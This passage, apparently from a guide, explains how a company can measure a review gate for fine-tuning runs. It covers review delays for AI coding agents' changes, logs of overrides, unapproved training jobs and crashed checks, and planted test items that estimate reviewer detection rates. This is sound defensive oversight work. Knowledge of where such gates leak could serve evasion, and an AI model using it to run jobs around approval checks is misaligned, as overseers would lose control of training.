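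One more new dataset would create a backlog. Coding agents make this more likely, because they can prepare runs faster than people can review them. LinearB's *AI in software development* found a similar pattern in 8.1 million proposed code changes. Changes from AI agents waited 17.6 hours for a review to begin, compared with 3.4 hours for changes people wrote without AI. LinearB sells software for managing development teams, and reviewers may have delayed the agents' changes for reasons other than volume. A company should still measure how long runs wait for review, since long delays give people a reason to bypass the gate.

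### Measuring a gate in use

These measurements come from coding and software releases, so they can't show how well a particular company's gate works for fine-tuning. The company can find out by keeping its own records:

| What to log | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Each hold, with its cause, waiting time and review time | Rules that cause too many false alarms, and hurried reviews |
| Each override, with the person's name and reason | Rules that are too strict, or reviewers who are too lenient |
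| Crashed, late or unreadable checks | Runs that may have passed without a working check |
| Training jobs without a matching approval | Ways around the gate |
| Later leaks or harmful answers, with the run's hashes | Problems that the gate missed |
| Planted test items, and whether anyone caught them | How often the scanner and reviewers notice a real problem |

Some of these records already exist. Docker can log whether a person, a rule or an automatic setting approved each command. According to AWS's *Serverless model customization*, SageMaker records which datasets, training jobs and deployments belong to each model. The company can compare those records with its approvals to find jobs that ran without approval. The logs should give the type and position of each item of personal data but not the item itself, so that they don't become another store of customers' details.

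An approval rate is hard to interpret without planted tests. If reviewers approve 97% of runs, they may be careless, or 97% of the runs may be fine. Later incidents help, but many leaks are never discovered, so a year without a known incident is weak evidence that reviewers are careful. Planted tests show directly whether problems get caught, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. The company could add tickets with an invented password to test the scanner, and false warranty replies or a changed setting to test the signer. The system must cancel the planted run even if the reviewer approves it.

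If reviewers catch 27 of 30 problems planted as tests, their estimated detection rate is 90%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. At 20 runs a week, thirty tests would be about 3% of a year's runs, so they would take little of the reviewers' time. The tests only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of problem someone thought to plant, so the company should vary them. It should also occasionally switch off the scanner and submit a harmless test file. If the job starts anyway, a real scanner crash would let customers' data through too.
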